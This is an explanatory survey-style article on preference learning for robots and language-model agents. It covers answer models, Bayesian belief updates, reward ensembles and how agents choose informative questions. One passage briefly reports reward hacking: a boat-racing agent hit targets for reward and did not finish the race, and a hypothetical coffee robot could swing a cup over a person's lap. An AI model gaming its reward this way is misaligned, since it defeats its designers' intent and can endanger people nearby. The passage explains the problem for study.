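# How learning agents ask people for preferences and show where they are uncertain

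## Teaching an agent, and what the agent can contribute

A learning agent is a program or robot that works out how to behave from experience, instead of following instructions written for every case. Some of that experience can come from people, who show the agent how to do a task, approve or disapprove of what it does, or pick the better of two attempts. Often the agent waits for whatever its teacher offers. It can also contribute by asking which of two behaviours the person prefers, or by showing where it is unsure so that the person knows what to teach next. Researchers have tried both methods on robots and game-playing programs, and more recently on agents built from language models.

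### Agents, policies and rewards

At each moment an agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, using a rule called its policy. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. The state is the image on the screen, the actions move the player's character, and the game's score supplies the reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

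Unlike a video game, carrying coffee doesn't come with a score. Suppose a robot arm has to move a full cup across a table, past a laptop and a person sitting nearby. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) includes a similar task, with a fragile ceramic cup that might slip. One complete run of the arm from start to goal is a trajectory, and the measurable aspects of a trajectory that may matter to the person are its features. The paper's task has eight features: the height of the arm's hand above the table, the tilt of the cup, and the hand's distance from the laptop, the person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Most people would not care about the distance from the apple. Our running example needs only two features, how close the cup comes to the laptop and how close it comes to the person.

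A common way to turn features into a reward is to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results:

reward = (laptop weight × distance from laptop) + (person weight × distance from person)

In a made-up example, path A passes 10 cm from the laptop and 60 cm from the person, and path B passes 40 cm from the laptop and 20 cm from the person. If both weights are 1, path A scores 70 and path B scores 60. If the laptop weight is 2, path A scores 80 and path B scores 100, so path B is now better even though it passes closer to the person. The ranking flips where the person weight is three quarters of the laptop weight. The robot can measure the distances, but it does not know the weights, because they describe what this particular person cares about. It has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the weights the person might have, and teaching narrows that belief.

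### Why a reward is hard to write by hand

For toy problems, the person or the manufacturer can type the weights in. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent finding its way through a grid, where a designer can subtract one point per step and add one point at the goal. In a more complicated setting, the designer has to foresee every obstacle and settle every trade-off in advance. In practice, designers write a reward, watch what the agent does, and rewrite the reward. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also describe an agent that was supposed to race a boat. Hitting certain targets along the track gave more reward than heading for the finish, so the agent learned to hit the targets. Researchers call this reward hacking. A coffee robot rewarded for speed and for distance from the laptop could do something similar by swinging the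 cup over the person's lap.

People also want different things. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, ask how anyone would write equations for safe driving, and point out that aggressive and defensive drivers would want different ones. People can differ in the form of a preference as well as in how much weight they give it. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), people stated how far a robot should keep kitchen utensils from a person. Six gave versions of the rule that sharper utensils belong further away. Another asked for a safety zone that no utensil may enter. Another did not mind where the spoon and spatula went, and wanted the knife kept further away than the fork, but only up to a certain distance, beyond which position didn't matter. A simple weight on distance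 cannot express that last preference, because it always treats more distance as better.

So the features can be wrong as well as the weights. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) includes this problem in its tests. A robot arm had to keep away from a laptop, stay close to a table or hold a cup upright, and in some conditions it started without the feature the task depended on. No choice of weights can make up for a missing feature. Metz, Lindner and colleagues go further in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They argue that in many real problems defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem, and that a true reward may not exist where people judge by taste and do so inconsistently.

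### Three kinds of teaching

In a demonstration, the person does the task or guides the agent through it, for instance by moving a robot arm by hand along the path they want. The agent records which action the person took in which state. It can then copy the person directly (behavioural cloning) or look for a reward under which the person's choices would have been the best ones (inverse reinforcement learning). Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned by cloning to fly along a forest trail, using images from cameras on a hiker. A known weakness of copying is that small errors carry the agent into situations the person never demonstrated, where it makes larger errors. Demonstrations also require a teacher who can do the task, and few people can pilot a helicopter well enough to teach it.

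Evaluative feedback asks less of the teacher, who only has to watch and judge. The standard scheme is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, which Knox and Stone (2009) set out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A TAMER agent learns to predict how much the trainer would approve of each action in the current state, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest version the prediction is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. When the trainer responds, for example with +1 for approval or −1 for disapproval, the agent updates each weight in its prediction:

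error = feedback − predicted feedback

new weight = old weight + (step size × error × feature value)

If the coffee robot predicts +0.2 for swinging over the laptop and the trainer presses the disapproval button, the error is −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on a feature whose value is 1 falls by 0.12. After a few presses, the detour has the higher prediction. If the trainer stays silent, the agent changes nothing, because silence may only mean that the trainer has looked away or left.

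Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, a TAMER agent does not try to add up future approval. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences of an action before judging it, so the judgement is a direct label on recent behaviour. This makes learning fast. In Knox and Stone (2008), *TAMER*, the agent cleared about 66 lines of Tetris per game by its third game, while the quickest of the self-taught programs they compared it with cleared 5. The best of those programs eventually played far better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. The trainer's skill need not limit the agent's. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) recounts an experiment in which a later version of TAMER, with a deep neural network as the predictor, became better at the task than the people who had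 trained it.

With preferences, the person compares two or more behaviours and picks the one they like best. Habibian and colleagues note that people struggle to score a robot's motion consistently on a scale from 0 to 1, and that choosing between a pair avoids the scale. The person doesn't have to judge by watching. In one application that Habibian and colleagues review, people walked in a robotic exoskeleton with different gait settings, and the robot adjusted its next suggestions to their responses. Each choice carries little information. If the person picks path B over path A, and never makes mistakes, the coffee robot learns only that the person weight is less than three quarters of the laptop weight. Real people do make mistakes, so the robot needs a formula that allows for them. How useful a comparison is therefore depends heavily on which two paths the robot offers.

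### Asking and showing

An agent can receive all of this teaching passively, but it can also contribute by asking questions. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) define a query as a request for certain information, which the teacher then provides. A preference query is one kind, and they discuss several others. The coffee robot could perform a path and ask whether it was right, move its hand to an awkward starting position and ask the person to demonstrate from there, or ask directly whether distance from the laptop matters. When Cakmak and Thomaz had twelve people learn short tasks from videos and ask whatever they liked, 82% of the questions were of this last kind, about some general aspect of the task.

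Alternatively, the agent can show that it is unsure and let the person decide what to teach. The literature has no settled name for this. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) uses "transparency" for the ways a learner communicates the state of its internal process, and favours gesture, gaze and hesitation. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "informative behaviour", and its agent draws a bar graph. Other papers refer to displaying or communicating uncertainty. "Uncertainty highlighting" is a convenient term for all of these, whether the signal is a bar, a glance, a coloured word or a sentence.

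The humanoid robot Simon both asked for examples and showed when it was uncertain. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) had people teach it to recognise pairs of paper shapes, such as a "snowman" made of a small circle above a large one. After each example, Simon requested a particular next one by pointing at one of the two shapes, looking towards a group of other shapes and lighting its ears in a colour. Red ears and a look at the small circles meant, roughly, "Can we put the small red circle here?" When the teacher tested Simon on an example, it nodded or shook its head, or shrugged if it was not certain. After a shrug, the teacher had to work out which example would help.

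The methods differ largely in whose knowledge they use. An agent that asks questions can target the weights it knows it cannot yet tell apart, but it can only ask in terms of the features it has. A shrug lets the person add what they may know, such as that the laptop is old and nobody minds if it gets wet, but they may also misread the shrug. With either method, the agent cannot control how the person responds. Cakmak and Thomaz had found in earlier work that people sometimes ignore a robot's question, particularly if they think it is a bad one. Li and colleagues found that their uncertainty display drew more feedback from trainers but led to worse performance.

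The boundary is not sharp either, because a question also conveys information about the learner. Chao and colleagues argue that a learner is inherently transparent if it chooses its own questions, since they reveal where its model is uncertain. Habibian and colleagues call this "implicit" communication and reserve "explicit" for signals that a designer adds on purpose.

### From active learning to language models

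The two methods have separate origins. Since the late 1980s, theorists of active learning have studied programs that choose which examples an "oracle", or source of answers, should label. Learning from human reward began with robotic and simulated dogs that people trained by the clicker method used on real dogs, and with Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO whose users rewarded and punished it with typed commands. Thomaz and Breazeal's work on teachable characters followed in 2005, TAMER in 2008 and Simon in 2010. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games by having people compare pairs of short clips, and OpenAI later used comparisons between written answers to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Pairwise comparison is now so common that, as Metz and colleagues observe, many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback"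 to mean only this method.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, point out that early theorists assumed the oracle answering an agent's questions was unbiased and consistent, but that real people's answers are often biased and inconsistent. An agent that learns from people can therefore be unsure either because it has too few answers or because the answers it has are unreliable.

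An agent may be uncertain because it lacks data. Suppose the robot Simon has to learn the concept "red", and the teacher presents a small red circle as a positive example. Seven hypotheses fit: red, small, circle, and every combination of them. A small green circle, labelled negative, reduces them to four. A large red circle, labelled positive, reduces them to two, and a small red square, also positive, leaves only "red". More teaching removes all of the uncertainty in this example, and well-chosen examples remove it quickly. The uncertainty display that Li and colleagues built measures this kind of uncertainty, since it is calculated from how well the trainer's past feedback covers the current situation.

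Uncertainty may also come from the teacher, who can be inconsistent or ambiguous. Repeating the question helps when the inconsistency is only carelessness. If a person prefers path B but picks the wrong path one time in five, with independent slips, the majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time. Suppose instead that the person wants the robot to keep well away from the laptop when it is open and well away from them when it is shut, but the robot has no feature for the lid. The answers split evenly, and a hundred more would measure the split precisely without settling which path to take today. The robot would do better to ask what changed between the two occasions. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing data epistemic and uncertainty from variable answers aleatoric, though in this example the variation would vanish if the robot had the missing feature.

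Teachers change over time, too. Knox and Stone describe human reward as a moving target because the trainer expects more as the agent improves, so an action that earned approval in the first game earns none in the third. They use a model that gives more weight to recent feedback. Old and new answers then conflict even though neither is a mistake, and an agent that averages them will look uncertain about what the person wants when the person has already decided.

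An agent may also fail to notice that its teacher is unreliable. If Simon's teacher had wrongly labelled the small red square as negative, "red circle" would have been the only hypothesis that fit all four examples, and Simon would have had no reason to shrug. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) lists both suboptimal and inconsistent feedback as ways in which human reward differs from the fixed reward of a game. Consistently bad feedback is harder for an agent to detect than inconsistent feedback, because it produces no disagreement for the agent to measure.

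## How an answer changes the agent's estimate

### From one choice to a new belief

To work backwards from an answer to the weights, the robot needs a formula for how likely a person is to give each possible answer. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

chance of choosing A = exp(β × reward of A) / [exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B)]

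Here exp is the exponential function and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the path with the higher reward more reliably. The rewards affect the choice only through the gap between them, because the formula can be written as 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). When the two rewards are nearly equal, the person picks each path about half the time.

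In another example with the coffee robot, the person chooses between two new paths. Each distance is scored from 0 (very close) to 2 (well clear). Path A scores 2 for distance from the laptop and 0 for distance from the person, while path B scores 0 for distance from the laptop and 2 for distance from the person. The example assumes that only three pairs of weights are possible, that the robot initially assigns them equal probability, and that β is 1. The person picks path A.

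| Weights (laptop, person) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A | Belief before | Belief after "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.333 | 0.587 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.333 | 0.079 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies its old belief in each set of weights by the chance of the answer under those weights, which gives 0.294, 0.040 and 0.167. It then divides each result by their total, 0.5, so that the new beliefs add up to 1. This posterior becomes the prior for the next answer. If the robot repeats the question and the person picks A again, the beliefs move to 0.746, 0.014 and 0.240. If the person picks B the second time, they move to 0.228, 0.228 and 0.543, which makes the even weights the most likely. The robot can't tell from these two answers whether the person made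 a careless slip or is really indifferent between the two paths.

Multiplying answers together like this is correct only if they are independent. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights. If a person picks A again to seem consistent with an earlier answer, this assumption fails and the robot counts one opinion twice.

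### Keeping a belief over many weights

In practice, weights can take any value, so a robot needs more than three candidates. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) used a list of 1,000 candidate rewards for small grid worlds and updated the probability of each one. Such lists grow quickly with the number of features. Allowing 20 possible weights for each of the eight features in the coffee task from *Asking Smarter Questions* would give about 26 billion combinations.

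The usual solution is to represent the belief as a sample of weight vectors, in which more probable vectors appear more often. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm is a common way to draw the sample. It starts from some weight vector and proposes a random change. For both the old and new vectors, it multiplies the prior by the probability of each answer so far. If the new vector has the higher product, the algorithm moves there. If it has the lower product, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. After the single answer "A", for example, it would accept a proposed move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) with probability 0.119 / 0.881, or about 14%. It never has to compute the total over all possible weights, because the total cancels out of the ratio.

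With a few hundred samples, the robot can answer most questions about its belief by counting. The probability that the person cares more about the laptop is the share of samples in which the laptop weight is larger, and the average of the samples is a reasonable single guess. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot drew a new sample after every answer so that its next question could reflect that answer.

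### Reward networks and ensembles

All of this assumes that somebody has written down the features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used no such features in their Atari experiments and in some with simulated robots. Instead, a neural network predicted a reward for each moment directly from what the agent observed and did. People compared clips lasting one or two seconds. The researchers added up the network's rewards for each clip and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the two sums into a predicted chance of each choice. They then trained the network to lower a penalty, which was minus the logarithm of the chance it had given to the person's actual choice. For example, the penalty is 0.13 if that chance was 0.881 and rises to 2.13 if it was 0.119.

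Meanwhile, the agent trained to increase the predicted reward, and people compared clips of its new behaviour. They typically took three to five seconds to answer a question, and each experiment with real people took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

A network trained this way gives a single best guess, with no measure of how uncertain it is. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble, a group of networks each fitted to a different random resample of the answers, and used the average of their predictions as the reward. The networks should agree where the answers determine the reward, but can differ where they don't. Suppose three networks estimate the chance that a person prefers one clip to another at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They disagree, so more answers would help. If all three predict 0.5, the average is the same, but they agree that the person is close to indifferent,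 so asking again would add little information.

Christiano and colleagues used this disagreement to choose questions, although they called it a "crude approximation" and doing so made performance worse in some tasks. Networks can all make the same mistake, and they can also disagree in ways that don't affect which choices they predict. For example, adding 5 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices, so two networks can match on every comparison and still differ by 5 on each clip. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, recommends a training penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, because these shifts would otherwise be mistaken for uncertainty.

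According to *RewardUQ*, ensembles are still the most common choice for the reward models that score language models' answers. But few researchers want to train several copies of a large network, so many now use one pretrained language model and train several small output networks on top of it, or several sets of small adjustments to its weights. Others use one network and switch off random parts of it on each pass. Another method is similar to the coffee robot's weighted sum. It uses the language model's internal representation of an answer as the features, applies a single layer of weights to them, and keeps an approximate bell-shaped belief over those weights.

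That last method scored best in most of the *RewardUQ* tests, but an ensemble of small output networks did better on one of the three training datasets. For the methods that leave the language model unchanged, results depended heavily on whether that model had already been trained to predict preferences. The tests measured accuracy and calibration, but not whether better uncertainty estimates led to better-behaved agents. Ensembles are also still used in control tasks. *UBP2* (2026) uses one to guide exploration while an agent learns from preferences, with a more elaborate measure of how far the members' reward predictions diverge.

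An ensemble is mainly a way to detect missing data. When people disagree, a single network can predict the spread of rewards as well as the average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests such models on four datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers, so the training label can be the share of people who chose each answer.

### Answers that carry more than a choice

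A choice between two paths carries at most one bit of information. The coffee example is worse, because the robot's belief in the even weights stays at exactly 0.333 whichever path the person picks. If the person is indifferent, the robot can't learn this from their answer, because they have no way of telling it.

An "about equal" button fixes that. Christiano and colleagues handled it simply, by training the network towards a 50% chance for each clip. If the person said that they could not compare the clips at all, the researchers threw the comparison away. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, gave the button its own place in the answer model, using a number δ for the smallest difference a person can notice. With β at 1, the formulas are:

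chance of "A" = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + reward of B − reward of A))

chance of "about equal" = (exp(2δ) − 1) × chance of "A" × chance of "B"

If δ is 0, the person never presses the button and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. If δ is 1, pressing it raises the belief in the even weights from 0.333 to 0.511. The button also makes the other answers more informative, because a person who picks A has chosen not to call the paths equal. In the 2019 simulations, the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had this option.

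Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, collects several other formats. One is a slider that shows how much the person prefers one path. A simple model treats the slider's position as the gap in reward plus random error. The weights (1, 0) predict a gap of 2 in favour of A, and the even weights predict 0. A reading of 1 is halfway between, so it leaves the two sets of weights equally likely, whereas a plain "A" would have favoured (1, 0). This works only if the person uses the slider consistently, which is some of the same difficulty with scoring that comparisons were supposed to avoid. People can also label each path "bad", "neutral" or "good". Unlike a comparison, these labels can show whether both paths are bad.

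The robot can also ask why a person prefers one option. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people compare two ways of driving a simulated car and then name the feature most responsible for their preference. In their model, the chance of naming a feature grows with its weight multiplied by how much the two trajectories differ on it. The robot multiplies this chance by the chance of the choice. In the coffee example, "A, because of the laptop" has the same effect as answering "A" twice.

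| Answer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A", with no other option | 0.587 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| "A", when "about equal" was available | 0.698 | 0.045 | 0.257 |
| "About equal" | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.511 |
| Slider at 1 towards A (typical error of 1) | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.495 |
| "A, because of the laptop" | 0.746 | 0.014 | 0.240 |

Ten people each answered 20 plain questions and 20 that also asked for a feature. When they later compared the two resulting cars, they chose the one trained with feature questions 74% of the time. They could also answer "I don't know" about the feature. This option helped in simulation, but when Basu and colleagues made their model of the person more realistic by predicting when people would use it, learning got much worse. The researchers suspect that the prediction interacted badly with their method of choosing questions. Feature questions also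 require features that people can recognise and name, and they usually can't do this with a neural network's features.

The same formula extends to rankings. The chance of ranking three paths in a given order is the chance of picking the first from all three, times the chance of picking the second from the remaining two. Six orders are possible, so a ranking can carry up to about 2.6 bits. More importantly, the agent can use rankings to detect that answers come from people who want different things.

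Suppose half of a household cares only about the laptop and half only about the person, and there is also a compromise path C that scores 1 on each distance. Across the household, answers split evenly on A against B, A against C and B against C. They would also split evenly in a household where every member had the even weights, since all three paths would then score 1.4. If each member answers one anonymous comparison, the agent cannot tell the two households apart, however many members answer. It could tell them apart from full rankings, because C comes in the middle much more often in the divided household. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that, with several types of annotator, pairwise answers cannot identify the mix of preferences and rankings of at least three options are necessary.

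### Where the answer model goes wrong

With a fixed β, the Bradley-Terry probability of a wrong answer approaches zero as the gap between two paths grows. At a gap of 10, it is about 1 in 22,000. People press the wrong button more often than that, and a single slip would lead the agent to almost rule out their true weights. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which gives every answer a probability of at least 5%.

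The coefficient also changes with the kind of question. When Basu and colleagues fitted β to a few pilot users, they got 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons that came with a feature question. At a reward gap of 1, those values give error rates of 17% and about 0.4%. Naming a feature may have made people think harder, but the feature method also picked different questions, tending to pick paths that differed in only a few ways. Either explanation is a reason not to use a single fixed β for both kinds of question.

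Ghosal and colleagues tested what happens when the robot gets β wrong. Their simulated people gave comparisons, demonstrations and commands to stop, with varying amounts of noise. When the feedback was very noisy, a robot that assumed β = 1 learned much worse rewards than one that estimated β first. Overestimating β harmed learning more than underestimating it. In the coffee example, suppose the true weights are (0, 1) and the person picks A by mistake. The robot's belief in the true weights drops to 0.079 if β is set to 1, and to 0.002 if it is set to 3. A β that is too low mostly makes the robot less certain, and if the person never errs, the true reward still fits their answers as well as any other. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when in doubt.

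β is hard to estimate because doubling every weight and halving β predicts the same answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the estimate needs a reward that is already known. Ghosal and colleagues get one by telling people which reward to assume. For example, the coffee robot could say "suppose you only care about the laptop" and then count the mistakes. Their experiments used 20 calibration answers, five for each of four known rewards, followed by five about the reward the robot was trying to learn. They chose this procedure for its simplicity, and suggest that in practice a robot could estimate β and the weights together.

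Inattention causes a different kind of error. Suppose a person with the even weights watches the laptop and never notices how close path A comes to them. They will tend to pick A, and after five such answers the robot's belief in (1, 0) is 94%. Estimating overall noise would not reveal this error, because the answers are consistent. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, telling 12 people which feature to watch improved the rewards the robot learned, which suggests that attention limits ordinary answers. The fix is to give each feature its own coefficient, so that a feature the person ignored has no effect on the update.

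The model also treats the person's weights as fixed from the first question to the last. Bıyık and colleagues made this more likely to hold in their study for *Asking Easy Questions* by first having participants rank the features to encourage consistency, which people at home will not usually do. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people expected to want a self-driving car that drove like them but preferred a more defensive one. For preferences that depend on what has just happened, Bıyık's dissertation proposes questions in two stages. The person picks a trajectory, and the next set of options starts where that one ended, so the robot can learn how the first outcome changes what they want next.

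Some preferences do not fit any set of weights, even at a single moment. Suppose a person prefers the path farther from themselves, unless the paths' distances from the laptop differ by at least 8 cm, in which case they prefer the one farther from the laptop. Path A passes 10 cm from the laptop and 50 cm from the person, path B 15 and 40, and path C 20 and 30. They prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. No reward can reproduce this, since A would have to score higher than itself. A robot using the Bradley-Terry model will treat the cycle as noise and fit compromise weights. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points to an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of giving each behaviour a single score, it predicts which of two behaviours the person would prefer and treats training as a game between two players, each trying to produce the preferred behaviour.

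## Choosing which question to ask

### Why random questions waste answers

If a robot picks the two paths for each question at random, it can often predict the answer. Suppose the coffee robot's paths vary independently in their distance from the laptop and from the person. In about half of all random pairs, one path is farther from both. Nearly everyone will choose that path, so the robot learns almost nothing about how the person weighs one distance against the other.

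Questions picked at random become less useful as the robot learns. The robot can use a suitable pair of paths to test whether the person weight is above or below three quarters of the laptop weight, and it can use other pairs to test other ratios. If the ratio could be anything from 0 to 1 and the person never makes mistakes, the robot can halve the remaining range with each question. After ten answers, the range is 1/1,024 of its original size. Testing ten ratios picked at random leaves about a sixth of the range on average, because most of the later ones fall outside the remaining range.

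Halving can also lead to questions that are very hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. If the robot chooses questions only to split the range in half, it may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 0 and 10 splits the range at the same point, and most people would find it much easier.

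### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose questions by how much "volume" the answer should remove from the belief. Volume here means the total belief before the robot rescales it to add up to 1. In the coffee example from the previous section, the answer "A" left a total of 0.5, so it removed half the volume. Since the robot doesn't know the answer in advance, it works out the average:

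expected volume removed = 2 × chance of "A" × chance of "B"

The robot predicts these chances by averaging over its belief. The result is largest, at 0.5, when the robot predicts that both answers are equally likely.

The method adjusted the controls of a simulated car, along with the traffic scenario, until it found two trajectories with a high score, rather than picking from a ready-made list. In a driving task with five features, it learned better weights than a version that searched a fixed sample of questions. It also beat a version that drew two sets of weights at random from the belief and showed the best trajectory for each.

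Sadigh and colleagues also proved that a robot that picks the best next question each time, and asks about three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, will remove at least 95% as much volume. The proof ignores errors from sampling and from the search.

A robot can remove volume without learning anything. If it shows the same path twice, the person picks each copy half the time, whatever their weights are. The unscaled belief in every set of weights halves, so the volume removed is 0.5, but rescaling restores the original belief. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question can score higher than this one. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the search usually stops at another question before it finds the useless one.

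An "about equal" button breaks the tie. With the button's threshold δ set to 1, the question comparing (2, 0) with (0, 2) removes 0.665 of the volume, and the question with two identical paths removes 0.642. But the margin is small, and almost identical pairs still score well.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question that is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights the most. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is counted in bits. For a question with two answers, where one has probability p, the entropy is

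−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit if the answers are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain. The expected reduction can be written in terms of the answers alone:

information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the weights were known

In the coffee example, the robot assigns (2, 0) and (0, 2) the same probability of being chosen, so the entropy of the answer is 1 bit. A person with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1) would choose the path they prefer 88.1% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.527 bits. A person with even weights would choose at random, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The average of these three entropies is 0.685 bits, so the robot can expect to gain 1 − 0.685 = 0.315 bits of information about the person's weights by asking the question.

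With a belief made up of M sampled weight vectors, the robot computes the same quantity as

(1/M) × sum over samples and answers of [P × log₂(P / average P)]

where P is the chance of that answer under that sample, and the average is over all the samples. The computation takes about as long as it does for volume removal. The table shows how the two rules score four questions, starting from equal belief in the three sets of weights.

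| Path A and path B | Predicted chance of "A" | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.315 |
| (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.005 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| (2, 2) and (0, 0) | 0.901 | 0.178 | 0.008 |

Volume removal cannot separate the top three rows because it depends only on how well the robot can predict the answer. Information gain also subtracts the person's own uncertainty. When two paths are nearly the same, the person is about as unsure as the robot, so the two terms cancel. Information gain therefore tends to produce questions that people can answer, without a separate term for ease. But an easy question can still be uninformative. Anyone can choose between (2, 2) and (0, 0), but the robot can already predict their choice.

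Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules in simulation on four tasks, including driving and a robot arm reaching among obstacles. The agent learned the weights faster with information gain in all four. They then asked 15 people about simulated tasks and 12 about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier, and volume removal sometimes gave them pairs they could not tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain.

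In simulation, choosing questions by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. Random pairs are often easy because one path is plainly better, so most of the advantage of information gain must come from learning more per answer. That advantage also depends on the answer model. The question comparing (2, 0) with (0, 2) still scores 0.315 bits for the inattentive person in the previous section, even though that person's answers mislead the robot.

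### Learning only what changes behaviour

Information gain counts every difference between weights, including differences that would never affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot will work in a kitchen with only two possible routes, which score (2, 0) and (0, 1). People with weights (1, 0) and people with the even weights both want the first route. If earlier answers have ruled out the weights (0, 1), the robot should take the first route. But if it still gives equal belief to the other two sets of weights, comparing (2, 0) with (0, 2) again has an information gain of 0.129 bits.

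Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, chose questions by the cost of being wrong. Their robot has a cost function, where lower is better, and regret compares the cost of the path it would take with the cost of the path the person would want. If the robot's path costs 12 under the person's true weights and the best path costs 10, the ratio is 1.2. To choose a question, the robot looks for two sets of weights that are both plausible and whose best paths would be bad for each other:

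score = belief in w₁ × belief in w₂ × (regret of w₁'s path under w₂ + regret of w₂'s path under w₁)

The robot then shows the person those two paths. Whichever answer they give, it can probably discard a path that would have been a serious mistake.

In simulated driving with four features, regret and information gain produced equally good behaviour after ten questions. Regret did better when the researchers added more features, and when a mobile robot had to learn penalties or rewards for 18 areas of a building. After five questions, almost every regret run had found the person's best route, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. Both methods learned the weights poorly, but the robot could take the right route with the wrong weights, which is a good reason to judge a method by the behaviour it produces.

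Wilde and colleagues also checked which kind of error predicts how well a car will do in a new traffic situation. The error in the car's behaviour during training had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in its behaviour in the new situation, while the error in its weights had a correlation of only 0.28. In the building, neither error predicted later performance. Learning which corridors to avoid on one route reveals little about the corridors on another, so a robot that learns only what affects its current route may have to ask again when the route changes.

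Regret questions were also easier to answer. The simulated driver had a 94% chance of answering them correctly, against 84% for information-gain questions, because paths tend to be easy to tell apart when confusing them would lead to a bad result. The study included no real people, though, and the rule requires a planner that can find the best path for any weights.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f that measures how similarly two reward functions behave, for instance whether they rank a set of trajectories in the same order. For each possible question, the robot considers each answer, updates its belief, and draws two sets of weights from the result. It picks the question for which f will be highest on average:

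score = sum over answers of [chance of the answer × average f(w, w′) after that answer]

In the two-route kitchen, f could be 1 if both sets of weights choose the same route and 0 otherwise. Once (0, 1) is ruled out, the average is 1, so no further question can raise it. The robot can work out the averages for every question from one set of samples of its current belief, a simplification that makes this practical.

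The function f can also describe a place where the robot has not worked yet. In one experiment, a simulated Sawyer arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers then tested the learned reward on a different arm, the Jaco. In another, the system asked about comments in a Reddit forum where people put questions to vets, and had to judge writing quality in a philosophy forum. The new rule beat information gain by up to 85% across these two experiments and a synthetic task with 15 features. All the answers came from a model of a person, tuned so that about 95% of them agreed with the true reward, so the results do not show whether people find these questions easy. The designer also has to know in advance roughly where the robot will work.

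There is some disagreement about how well one-at-a-time selection works in theory. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues gave a proof that it is close to optimal for information gain. Ellis and colleagues, who include Bıyık, cite later work for the view that information gain has no known guarantee. They prove a guarantee for their own rule, but only if f meets certain mathematical conditions, which the common rules do not meet.

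### Relevant questions for an agent that is still learning

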